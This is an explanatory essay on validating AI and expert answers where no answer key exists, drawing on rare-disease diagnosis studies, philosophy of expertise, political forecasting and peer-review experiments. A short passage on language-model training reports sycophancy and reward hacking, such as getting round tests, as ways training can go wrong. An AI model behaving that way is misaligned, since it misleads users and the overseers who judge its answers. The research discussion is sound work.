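# Validating AI answers in domains without ground truth

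## What does it mean to validate an answer without an answer key?

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, known independently of the person or system being tested. A teacher marking an arithmetic test has it, and so does a technician checking a thermometer in melting ice. The term came into computing from remote sensing, where it meant data that people collected on the ground to calibrate measurements taken from above. When ground truth is available, testing a source of answers is mostly routine. The tester asks the questions, compares the replies with the answer key, and counts the errors.

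Many important questions have no answer key to consult, such as whether a pension reform adopted this year will leave a country richer in thirty years, or whether a three-hundred-page proof contains a gap. People have long asked experts such questions and then had to decide which experts to believe. They now also ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

### One diagnosis and one diagnostician

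Verification and validation are terms from measurement and engineering. The international vocabulary kept by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines verification as providing "objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements" (*2.44 verification*). Validation also requires that those requirements be "adequate for an intended use" (*2.45 validation*). For example, a laboratory with a sound procedure for measuring nitrogen in water can also validate it for human blood serum, but that is a separate task. People who work on AI use both words loosely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted the inconsistency in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) and was still asking the public for help with the definitions a year later in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

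For answers to questions, verification is best defined narrowly as checking whether a particular answer is correct, and validation as gathering evidence that a source of answers is reliable enough for a stated use.

A medical study shows how far apart these can be. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI gave a reasoning model, o3 Deep Research, the records of 376 patients whose cases specialists had already analysed without success. The model proposed explanations and cited evidence for them. After expert review, further testing and clinical confirmation, physicians established a diagnosis in 18 cases, or 4.8% (OpenAI, 2026). One patient, Kyra, learned at 28 that myofibrillar myopathy, a rare muscle-wasting disorder, had caused almost two decades of illness. Experts made the final decision in each case, and a certified clinical laboratory confirmed each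 diagnosis before the family was told, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026).

Those eighteen diagnoses have been verified, and they stand regardless of what anyone thinks of the model. A doctor deciding how far to trust the model's next suggestion learns much less from them. The doctor would need to know how many of its other suggestions were wrong, and for what sort of patient. The remaining 358 cases can't supply this, because the lack of a confirmed diagnosis doesn't mean the model was wrong.

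*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took up the question about the source by pooling 15 studies with some 39,500 cases. The systems ranked the correct diagnosis first 43.3% of the time. That average is not much use by itself because accuracy varied with the test cases. It was 52.0% on one collection and 21.7% on another that had a larger share of the very rarest diseases. One system scored 47.6% on diseases that had appeared in its training data and 7.0% on diseases that had not. A diagnostician's reliability can therefore be stated only for a particular population of patients, which is why the definition of validation has to mention a use. Most of the models in these studies belong to the GPT-4 generation, so the percentages are out of date for current systems. Two gaps in the testing are harder to dismiss. No study had followed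 a system prospectively in a working clinic, and in 18 of the 19 evaluations the test cases might have leaked into the training data.

### Four ways to lack a key

An answer may exist but be too difficult or expensive to obtain, as is often the case with rare diagnoses. Most rare diseases have a genetic cause, so the answer is in the patient's cells, but finding it takes sequencing, specialists and repeated rounds of tests. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) studied 90 cases from an American programme for patients whom other doctors could not diagnose, and found a median of 7.6 years between the first symptoms and the end of the evaluation. The difficulty of obtaining answers also affects which patients get one. A pathologist can determine whether a tumour is cancer from a piece of tissue, but *Using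 a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* points out that doctors take tissue only when they already strongly suspect cancer. The answer key therefore covers those patients and few others.

A thirty-year policy forecast is hard to validate for a different reason. It will eventually take little effort to check, but the government has to act long before then. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point about business strategies in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Whether a strategy made money is easy to measure, but each measurement takes a long time and there are few of them. A forecaster who makes only thirty-year forecasts might see one or two scored in a working life. If the question is whether a reform made the country richer than it would otherwise have been, the outcome after thirty years will not settle it by itself, since nobody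 will have observed the same country without the reform.

A long proof is hard to validate because perhaps only a few dozen people can follow it, and everyone else has to take their word. The proof either establishes its conclusion or it doesn't, and checking it doesn't depend on future events. Carlsmith counts mathematics among the fields where evaluation works well, even when human readers do it without a theorem prover (a program that checks each step of a formal proof). But that judgement is about mathematicians evaluating mathematics, and a foundation officer deciding whether to fund work that builds on the proof is in a much weaker position.

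People dispute whether some questions have a correct answer at all. For example, philosophers disagree about how much weight a government should give to people who will live two centuries from now, compared with people alive today, and about whether that question has a correct answer. Carlsmith groups philosophy with futurism as "conceptual" fields, which can't rely on experiments or formal methods and have a much weaker record of consensus. Weak consensus doesn't rule out a correct answer, because people may be bad at converging on one that exists. But if there is none, "reliable" loses its ordinary meaning, and validation would have to test something else, such as whether the answerer applies its own principles consistently.

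The distinction matters because different things help in each case. A hospital can pay for full sequencing on a sample of its patients, and a foundation can hire referees. Money can't make 2056 come sooner, and it is unclear what it would buy in the moral case. Real questions often combine these problems. Kyra's diagnosis was both costly and late, since geneticists keep discovering disease genes and a test that is negative today may be positive later.

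### Keys made out of opinion

When ground truth is missing, people commonly build a substitute from expert opinion and still call it ground truth. Medical researchers are fairly open about doing this. According to *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013), most conditions have no single error-free test, so researchers may convene a panel of experts whose verdict becomes the patient's "final diagnosis". Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 studies that used such panels, more than a third of them on psychiatric disorders. Panels most often had two members, and only 29 of the studies explained what happened when members disagreed.

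Machine learning uses the term "ground truth" more loosely. The glossary of *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, which means whatever the label is. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) repeats an international standard's definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". In education research, *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single coefficient of agreement between human raters often determines whether their ratings count as "ground truth". None of these usages keeps the requirement of independence, even though two raters can agree and both be wrong.

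An imperfect answer key penalizes correct answers where the key is wrong and rewards correlated errors, meaning mistakes that fall on the same questions as the key's. Suppose that 100 of 200 people are ill, and that the reference test used as the key misses 10 of the ill and wrongly flags 10 of the healthy. The reference then labels 100 people ill. A new test that never errs agrees about only 90 of them, so its sensitivity (the share of ill people that a test detects) is measured as 90% when it is really 100%. A test that repeats every mistake of the reference is measured as 100% sensitive, though it misses 10 ill people.

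If an AI model ever outdoes the panel that wrote the answer key, its score will not reflect that. And if another language model supplies the labels, as is increasingly common, the result may be what Thomas and colleagues call circular validation.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some answers are hard to grade even with unlimited time and money, because it is unclear what a good answer would be. Tasks like this are called fuzzy. They lack clear criteria for success, and competent experts may disagree about them. Examples include deciding what a batch of experiments implies or which line of research deserves the next grant. A crisp task has clear criteria, and competent experts agree on whether an answer meets them. Both terms come from Jan Leike's November 2024 post "Crisp and fuzzy tasks" on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*.

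Fuzziness and missing ground truth are separate problems. "Income per head will exceed a given figure in 2056" is precise, though nobody can check it for thirty years. "The reform will have been a success" is fuzzy, and will still be fuzzy in 2056 even with every statistic available. The long proof is also precise, though hardly anyone can grade it. Conversely, nobody can write out full criteria for what counts as a photograph of a bus, yet nearly everyone can recognize one.

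*Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "fuzzy" more broadly, for any task that is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether someone reached a known goal. This seems too broad here, because more effort can settle whether someone reached a known goal, but an unclear goal requires somebody to decide what they want first. Fuzzy tasks are hard to grade, so few of them get into benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models. Models also tend to do best on tasks where they can measure their own progress, and those tasks are easy to put in a benchmark. If the post is right, benchmark scores therefore overstate what models can do on other work. Part of the evidence is anecdotal, namely that models seem to do worse where people grade by hand.

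### Judging the output or judging the process

A person who can't check an answer can still ask where it came from. Carlsmith calls an evaluation output-focused to the extent that it examines the answer itself, and process-focused to the extent that it examines whatever produced the answer. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate could read it and try to understand its claims, which is output-focused, or look into its authors' reputations and the peer review, which is process-focused. Nearly everyone outside physics would have to rely on the process-focused evaluation.

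Most actual judgement mixes the two, often without anyone noticing. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is judging the story, but also assuming that Bob could not invent so much consistent detail. If Bob were far cleverer than the detective, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a code review may be thorough enough to catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss a bug the employee took care to hide, so how much a clean review proves depends on whether the employee is the kind of person who would hide bugs.

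This distinction is separate from the one between verification and validation, since both can draw on evidence about outputs and evidence about processes. Although verification sounds output-focused, the clinicians who accepted the laboratory's confirmation of Kyra's diagnosis relied partly on the laboratory's certificate, which is evidence about a process. Validation always ends in a claim about a process, but the best support for that claim is usually a long run of individually checked outputs. When outputs can't be checked, evidence about the process matters more, and the problem becomes one of generalisation: whether a source that does well on the questions people can check also does well on the ones they can't.

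When a human colleague gives an answer, the reader usually has some process evidence already, because there are decent grounds for thinking that the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith thinks such grounds may be harder to find with an AI system because of how developers make these systems.

### How language models learn to answer

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no special tendency to give correct answers. Developers then train it on human feedback. People rate or compare its answers, and developers adjust the model until its answers get higher ratings, often using a second model that predicts those ratings. Where a computer can mark the answers, as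 with a program that must pass tests or a mathematics problem with a known result, an automatic check replaces the human raters.

In the later stages of training, the model learns whatever its evaluation actually rewards. Higher ratings mean better answers if raters can tell right answers from wrong ones; otherwise they mean answers that look better to the raters. Carlsmith lists what can go wrong: sycophancy, where the answer plays to the evaluator's biases; reward hacking, where the model gets a high score by cheating, for instance by getting round the tests; and evaluators simply not knowing how to judge the answer. Among the four running examples, a developer can train on diagnoses that a laboratory has confirmed, but for the moral question has only somebody's approval to train on.

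*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that AI answers are harder to validate than human ones in AI safety research. It predicts that AI will make more undetected systematic errors there than people do.

A rival claim is that AI systems might be validated in areas where human experts never were. Shyr and colleagues' study suggests why. GPT-4o, now an old model, included the exact diagnosis in its list of suggestions for 13.3% of the 90 patients, at about five seconds and three cents a case. The physicians' figure, 5.6%, came from historical records, because nobody could ask the same physicians to see the same patients afresh. But testers can give a model the same case again, reword it, or alter one symptom, and see whether its answer changes. The study could not include patients whom doctors had never diagnosed, since all 90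 needed a final diagnosis to score against. The two claims are compatible, because a machine's individual answers might be harder to verify than a person's even if the machine itself is easier to test.

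## How do people choose an expert when they cannot check the answer?

A foundation officer asks two mathematicians whether a three-hundred-page proof is sound. One says it is, and the other says there is a gap on page 140. The officer doesn't know enough mathematics to tell who is right and won't have time to learn it before the grant deadline. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/2-expert problem in *Experts* (2001), and most later work starts from that paper.

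In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. In the 1980s the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Alvin Goldman thinks this goes too far, because a layperson who has no idea why a proof works may still have reasons to think that one mathematician's grounds are better than another's.

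Goldman defines expertise by truth rather than reputation. An expert has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. Being slightly less wrong than everyone else is not enough. A novice can't observe expertise directly, so Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might indicate it: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

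### Arguments

The officer could listen to the two mathematicians argue. To accept a conclusion because of the argument for it, the officer would have to know that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell whether it is true. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, so the officer mostly has to judge by how the exchange goes. If one mathematician answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. Goldman regards this as a real but inconclusive sign of expertise. Speed and fluency are weaker signs, since a well-coached courtroom witness has them too.

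Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, argues that debate may favour the person who is wrong. Someone defending a flat Earth only needs to prepare plausible-sounding answers to a short list of familiar scientific arguments. The scientist can't prepare for everything, because the number of bad arguments for a flat Earth is unlimited. Outside a live debate, a fake expert can also have a language model write the rebuttals. Harris is equally doubtful about judging experts by their apparent humility and open-mindedness, since unreliable people often make a show of both. The flat-Earth case is extreme, and two honest mathematicians are both constrained by the proof in front of them, but a novice may not know which kind of dispute they are watching.

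### Agreement, and whether numbers count

The officer could also ask how many other mathematicians are on each side. Goldman's objection begins with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The officer would learn no more from polling a thousand followers than from asking the guru.

A little probability makes the point exact. Suppose a mathematician accepts 80% of sound proofs and 20% of unsound ones. Approval is then four times as likely if the proof is sound, so an officer who began at even odds should now be 80% confident. A second mathematician with the same record, whose mistakes have no connection with the first one's, multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. A follower who always repeats the first mathematician multiplies them by one. The follower doesn't even have to be loyal. Someone who echoes the first mathematician only 40%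 of the time still adds nothing, provided the figure is 40% for sound and unsound proofs alike. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. For a second expert Y to add anything to a first expert X on some hypothesis H, the following has to hold:

P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is false)

Y can meet this condition by working separately or by looking for objections to X's reasons that X missed, so Y need not be completely independent of X. But the novice needs some idea of how each expert came to their view. A small group of reliable, fairly independent experts can outweigh a large group without those qualities. Goldman says that if creation scientists came to outnumber evolutionary scientists, that alone would not give a novice reason to switch sides.

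David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), replies that the principle behind the guru example is not always true. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reply with the example of a weather forecaster in Porto Alegre. Sensible people who repeat the forecast may know nothing about weather but a good deal about which forecasters have been right. They are non-discriminating reflectors, because they would repeat whatever this forecaster predicted, but their choice of this forecaster is still evidence in the forecaster's favour.

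Barnett's *Belief Dependence* uses a logic exam to discuss a related argument that Jennifer Lackey made in 2013. A student who wants to cheat sees that Anna has answered "not-p" while Beth and Chad have both answered "p", and then learns that Chad copied Beth. Lackey argues that Chad's agreement still adds some support for "p" if he double-checked the answer, or at least made sure that Beth was good at logic. If he would have copied any answer at all, his agreement adds no support, but Lackey attributes this to Chad's irrationality and sees no need for a special rule about dependent opinions.

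Barnett answers with a case in which nobody copies and nobody is irrational. Dawn judges the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of other people judge it from the strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should be undecided, because there are only two pieces of evidence, the head movements and the strut. Barnett concludes that the weight of agreement depends on whether the onlooker could have predicted it, and here the onlooker knows what the other strut-watchers will say once one of them has spoken.

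This account seems right, and it also explains Coady's forecaster. Hearing people repeat a forecast shows the novice that they trust the forecaster, but once the novice knows that, hearing them repeat tomorrow's forecast adds no evidence. So dependent opinions can be evidence about a source without being further evidence about the weather. In practice, though, the novice usually can't see which method the experts are using. Two mathematicians who trained in the same school may make correlated errors even if they have never spoken.

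### Credentials and motives

Credentials are also a form of agreement. A university that awards a doctorate certifies that its examiners think the holder has mastered the field's methods and accepts its basic facts, which is valuable if the examiners are reliable. American courts have used similar evidence to decide which scientific testimony to admit. Goldman notes that from 1923 to 1993 the test was whether the method behind the testimony was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court then made general acceptance one of four criteria, which also include peer review and publication. A judge who applies either of these two criteria still relies on what other experts think, and has to know which experts to consult. Phony credentialing bodies exist, and Harris points out that experts can spot them far more easily than laypeople can.

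Motives are easier for an outsider to assess. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not by itself prove that sponsorship distorted the results, since companies may have paid for studies of the more promising drugs. Still, a novice choosing between two otherwise equal experts has reason to prefer the one with nothing to gain from the answer.

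That helps only when the experts' interests differ. A whole field may overstate its evidence to outsiders because it competes with other fields for money. Its credentials and its consensus will then carry the same bias. False accusations of bias are also easy to make. Critics of a scientific consensus often say that the scientists are motivated by money, and a layperson may find this as easy to believe as a true accusation against an oil company.

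### Track records

Goldman thinks past success may be a novice's best evidence for choosing an expert. Scoring an expert's past answers seems to require expertise, but Goldman argues that novices can later check some statements that only experts could assess at first. In 2000 hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will know. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can't say what is wrong with it but can tell when it is running again.

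An expert who repeatedly succeeds at questions with many possible answers is unlikely to be succeeding by luck. A doctor, for example, has to choose a treatment from tens of thousands of medicines. Since some patients recover without treatment, the novice also needs to know how treated patients compare with untreated ones.

Track records also support the other kinds of evidence. If some experts have good track records, a novice can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts trained or vouch for. Credentials and the number of experts who agree are then backed by more than the profession's opinion of itself.

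Novices often can't get an expert's track record. Jurors have no opportunity to research the expert witnesses, and some fields produce little that a layperson could score. Harris gives the examples of history, which makes few predictions, and climate science, whose predictions are often complex or distant. By the time a novice can check a thirty-year pension forecast, it is too late for the result to be of use. It is unclear what event could ever let a novice check an answer about how much weight to give people two centuries from now.

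### Cognitive islands

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a domain obvious if it produces results whose success an average adult can recognize. Axe-throwing is obvious because anyone can hand the supposed expert an axe and point to a target. Aeronautical engineering is obvious only as a whole. A passenger can't assess one engineer's calculations but can see that planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the profession and therefore its licences. Obviousness comes in degrees. Checking an accountant's work, for example, might take some algebra.

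A domain is subtle if it has no test whose result outsiders can understand. Number theory is a plausible example, since Nguyen admits to being unable to tell a good proof in it from mechanically generated garbage. A subtle domain can become less subtle. If someone writes out a long proof in a form that a theorem prover accepts, a foundation officer has a result they can understand, although they still need a mathematician to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem.

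Outsiders can also identify experts in some subtle domains by starting from a related domain whose results they can check. The philosopher Philip Kitcher described how scientists judge one another by "calibration". A scientist calibrates a colleague directly by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, and indirectly by relying on the opinions of third parties they have already calibrated directly. Nguyen adapts the indirect version for people who have no opinions of their own to start from. Anyone can see that nuclear reactors work, which is a reason to trust nuclear engineers. The engineers depend on particle physics, so the outsider has a reason to trust particle physicists as well. This trust presumably extends only to the physics that engineers use, since a working reactor is little evidence for a theory that no engineer has ever used.

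Nguyen's cognitive islands are domains that are subtle, meaning they have no test an outsider can use, and isolated, meaning they have no links to a domain with such a test. Morality and aesthetics are the most likely candidates, and philosophy is another possibility. Nguyen does not insist that any of them is a perfect island, and allows for near-islands, or "cognitive swamps", where tests and links exist but are hard to use. High-end finance before the mortgage crash may have been one. Elijah Millgram, whose work Nguyen draws on here, thinks that every academic discipline is at least subtle. A dean approving a new professor can't judge the candidate's work and relies on the department. Its members often count the candidate's publications, which leaves the judgement to specialists in an even narrower field.

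### Is advice any use on an island?

Cholbi, in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007), argues that nobody can make use of moral experts, even if they exist. Moral experts don't need advice, and non-experts can't tell who the experts are, because it takes moral expertise to recognize good moral advice or reasons. Nguyen points out that the argument also needs morality to be isolated as well as subtle, since otherwise a novice could calibrate indirectly. But the argument would then apply to every domain that is both subtle and isolated, which Nguyen calls a cognitive island, and so it would prove too much. If music is a cognitive island, trained musicians should have no use for each other's advice, yet they ask for it all the time.

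Nguyen argues that it is a mistake to divide people into complete novices and experts who need no help. Most people asking for moral advice are somewhere in between. A teacher who has to decide today whether to report a student for plagiarism may defer to a colleague who usually reaches the same conclusions, only faster. People who know that they misjudge racial matters may ask a friend whose judgement has proved good on other moral questions. Someone hurt by a spouse's remark may ask a friend whether they are overreacting. Cholbi's conclusion still holds for complete novices, but few people are complete novices in morality. Many are in macroeconomics, so if that turns out to be an island, a voter comparing two parties' economic policies would have serious difficulty telling which experts to trust.

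Partly competent people face a different difficulty, which Nguyen calls the agreement problem. If they judge advisers by whether the advisers agree with them, it seems they can never rate anyone above themselves, since every disagreement will look like the adviser's mistake. Nguyen replies that they can also consider how the agreement came about. If an academic adviser keeps challenging a student's views with new arguments that the student usually ends up accepting, the student has a reason to think the adviser knows more. A friend who points out details in a painting that the viewer had missed earns trust in the same way. This reply depends on the student being a decent judge of arguments, because an adviser who was merely very good at finding arguments the student would accept would leave the same impression.

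Nguyen finds no way around the third problem, licensing. To license experts publicly is to identify and rank them in a way all sides accept, so that they can settle disputes. Nguyen takes up an argument from Sarah McGrath, who observes that morality has no equivalent of an eye exam to show whose judgment is faulty. People with different moral views will choose different experts, or rank the same ones differently, much as libertarians and progressives might do with economists. People who already think alike can license experts for their own use. But a government can't end an argument about its duties to future people by appointing a panel of moral experts, because people would then argue about who should be on the panel.

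### Runaway echo chambers

People with partial competence in a domain can choose experts, but their choices will reflect the competence they already have. Nguyen describes a "runaway personal echo chamber," which arises when a person relies on other experts to check their beliefs, uses those same beliefs and abilities to choose the experts, and has no independent way to discover that the process has failed. For example, a racist looking for moral guidance will pick advisers who seem perceptive to a racist. The advisers confirm and sharpen the racist's views, which then guide the next choice of adviser.

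This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. In more familiar echo chambers, broadcasters deliberately turn their audience against other sources. Many of the claims made there, such as those about medicine or the climate, can be tested in some outside way, so people need something like a preference for comfort over evidence to keep believing them. On an island, where no such test is available, a conscientious person who seeks second opinions can end up further from the truth with each one.

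One proposed remedy is to count everyone's opinion instead of choosing an expert. Bert Baumgaertner tested this in computer models of people who influence one another. It worked only when he assumed that confident people are more often right. Otherwise, the process promoted the most deeply entrenched beliefs. Nguyen concludes that on a true island, anyone who starts with bad enough abilities cannot escape the trap.

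How many people that includes depends on how their errors are distributed. Someone who is mostly right but wrong about one thing can find a friend without the same blind spot, as in Nguyen's example, but someone who is mostly wrong can't. Both will feel that their advisers are sensible, so neither can use that feeling to tell which kind of person they are.

### Questioning experts separately

A novice with access to several supposed experts can separately ask them the same questions and compare their answers. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders swear that they saw her with a lover under a tree. Daniel questions them separately, and they name different kinds of tree. The foundation officer could separately ask two mathematicians who both vouch for the proof which lemma the main theorem depends on most. If their answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the officer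 can notice this without knowing any mathematics. If the answers match, and the mathematicians had no chance to prepare together, they probably did not make their answers up on the spot.

Theoretical computer science has a much stronger version of this idea. A checker with limited computing power can question two far more powerful provers that can't communicate. With well-chosen questions, the checker can confirm answers to problems it could never solve alone, and will very probably detect false answers. But the result applies to precisely defined computational claims, and has no direct equivalent for claims about what people will do in thirty years or what is fair to them. It also verifies only one claim at a time, whereas a novice choosing an adviser needs to validate the adviser.

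Questioning experts separately doesn't reveal errors they share. A guru's followers would give matching answers in separate rooms, and so would millions of people who base their answers on the same chicken's strut.

People who cannot check an answer can sometimes still confirm that someone else has an ability they lack. Someone who can't tell red from green can show another person two balls that differ only in colour, hide them, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask whether they were swapped. Someone guessing would get twenty rounds right about once in a million attempts. Success shows that the other person sees a difference, though the questioner still has to take their word for which ball is red. Similarly, if moral advisers in separate rooms sorted a long list of unfamiliar cases in the same way, this would show that they were responding to something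 in the cases. They might be recognising a moral truth, or applying a doctrine they all learned from the same teacher.

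## How reliable are the usual checks on human experts?

A foundation officer who can't follow a proof may rely on the author's experience, a referee's approval or the journal's reputation. Researchers can test such checks by giving experts cases with known answers and counting the mistakes, or by repeating a check on the same material to see whether the verdict changes. They have done this with forecasters, scientific reviewers and fingerprint examiners, and some of these groups did far better than others.

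### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that observable cues reliably indicate what will happen next. The expert also needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

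Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, they identified the cues the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A stock trader fails the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

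Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid and confirmed it by feeling the patient's tongue. The physician did not wash between patients, so the examination spread the disease and made the predictions come true.

Kahneman and Klein apply the conditions to tasks, not to whole professions. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Everyone, including the auditor, has trouble seeing where the skill stops. Confidence is a poor guide because it depends more on the consistency of the information than on its quality. Kahneman learned this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. Results from the training school showed that the interviewers' assessments had almost no predictive value, but Kahneman still felt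 sure about each new candidate.

Where cues are weak, a simple formula often does better than an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with clinicians. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from giving the same cue the same weight every time.

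An outsider can apply the two conditions without knowing any of the field's answers. The foundation officer could ask a mathematician how often referees find out that a proof they approved was wrong, and how soon. If the reply is "often and soon", it would show only that referees have had the chance to become skilled, and somebody would still have to score their judgments to find out whether they did.

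### Political forecasts

Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions about political and economic events from 284 officials, professors, journalists and others. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes a typical question. It offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock measured calibration, which is whether outcomes given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and discrimination, which is whether the forecaster gives higher probabilities to outcomes that happen than to those that don't.

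On the University of Pennsylvania's page *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, Tetlock calls his results sobering. The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance, and usually less accurate than a simple rule that extended past trends. Those with the largest media profiles tended to do worse than their lesser-known colleagues, which is a reason to be wary of choosing experts by reputation. Experts who relied on one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas, especially on long-term forecasts in their own field.

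Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They ask whether anyone could know what the twentieth century would have been like if the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose view Collins discusses, drew the milder conclusion that Tetlock had picked hard questions, and that experts who do badly on those may still know a great deal that other people don't.

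Later evidence shows that some political forecasting is possible. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament with about 500 questions, such as whether a country would leave the European Union by a given date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team. Its best forecasters stayed accurate from year to year and across different kinds of question, and even simple training in probability improved people's forecasts. So a forecaster can build a track record, at least on questions that resolve within a few years. Nobody has a comparable record for thirty-year pension forecasts, and Tetlock's earlier results give little reason to assume that short-range skill would extend that far.

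### Two committees, the same papers

Peer review is the usual check on research. NeurIPS, among the leading conferences in machine learning, a field where conference papers count as major publications, has twice tested whether separate committees reach the same verdict on the same paper. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees, neither of which saw the other's reviews. Their successors repeated the experiment in 2021 without telling the committees about it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results of the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those of the second.

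| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| The same share if both committees had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If the organisers had run the review process again, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. The committees still did better than chance. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. Agreement was lowest on the most highly rated papers. If the conference had accepted only the papers that a committee chose for talks or special notice, the other committee would have rejected 89% of them.

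Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to individual reviewers. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

where f_i is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, b_j is how generous reviewer *j* is in general, and ε_ij is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Fitted to about 6,000 scores, the model gave variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With general generosity removed, 1.27/(1.28 + 1.27), or half of the remaining variation, was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. The same problem seems to exist elsewhere. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in reviews at ICLR, another machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025, and its simulation of two committees gave about the same disagreement as the 2021 experiment.

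The judgments that reviewers share may also be inaccurate. There is no ground truth about which papers deserved acceptance, so Cortes and Lawrence used citations seven years later as a rough substitute. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.05, which was not significant. Among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising weak papers but poor at recognising strong ones. Part of this difference may be statistical, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a correlation is harder to detect over a narrow range.

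After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews of papers the two committees had disagreed on. In 48% of responses, the leader called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the leader stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the leader thought the other committee was right. Many split decisions therefore reflect taste or the need to draw a line somewhere among borderline papers. But in some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. Running a review twice can't show how often both committees miss the same error.

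### Papers with planted errors

To measure what peer reviewers miss, researchers working with the medical journal *BMJ* disguised three published reports of randomised trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. They tested 607 of the journal's reviewers (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*). The average reviewer caught 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%.

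The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, but not what to look for. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), an earlier report on the same trial, says that knowing this may have made them either more careful or less careful. It also reports that reviewers given a day's workshop or a self-study package found about three errors in the next paper, compared with 2.1 in the untrained group. Six months later the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

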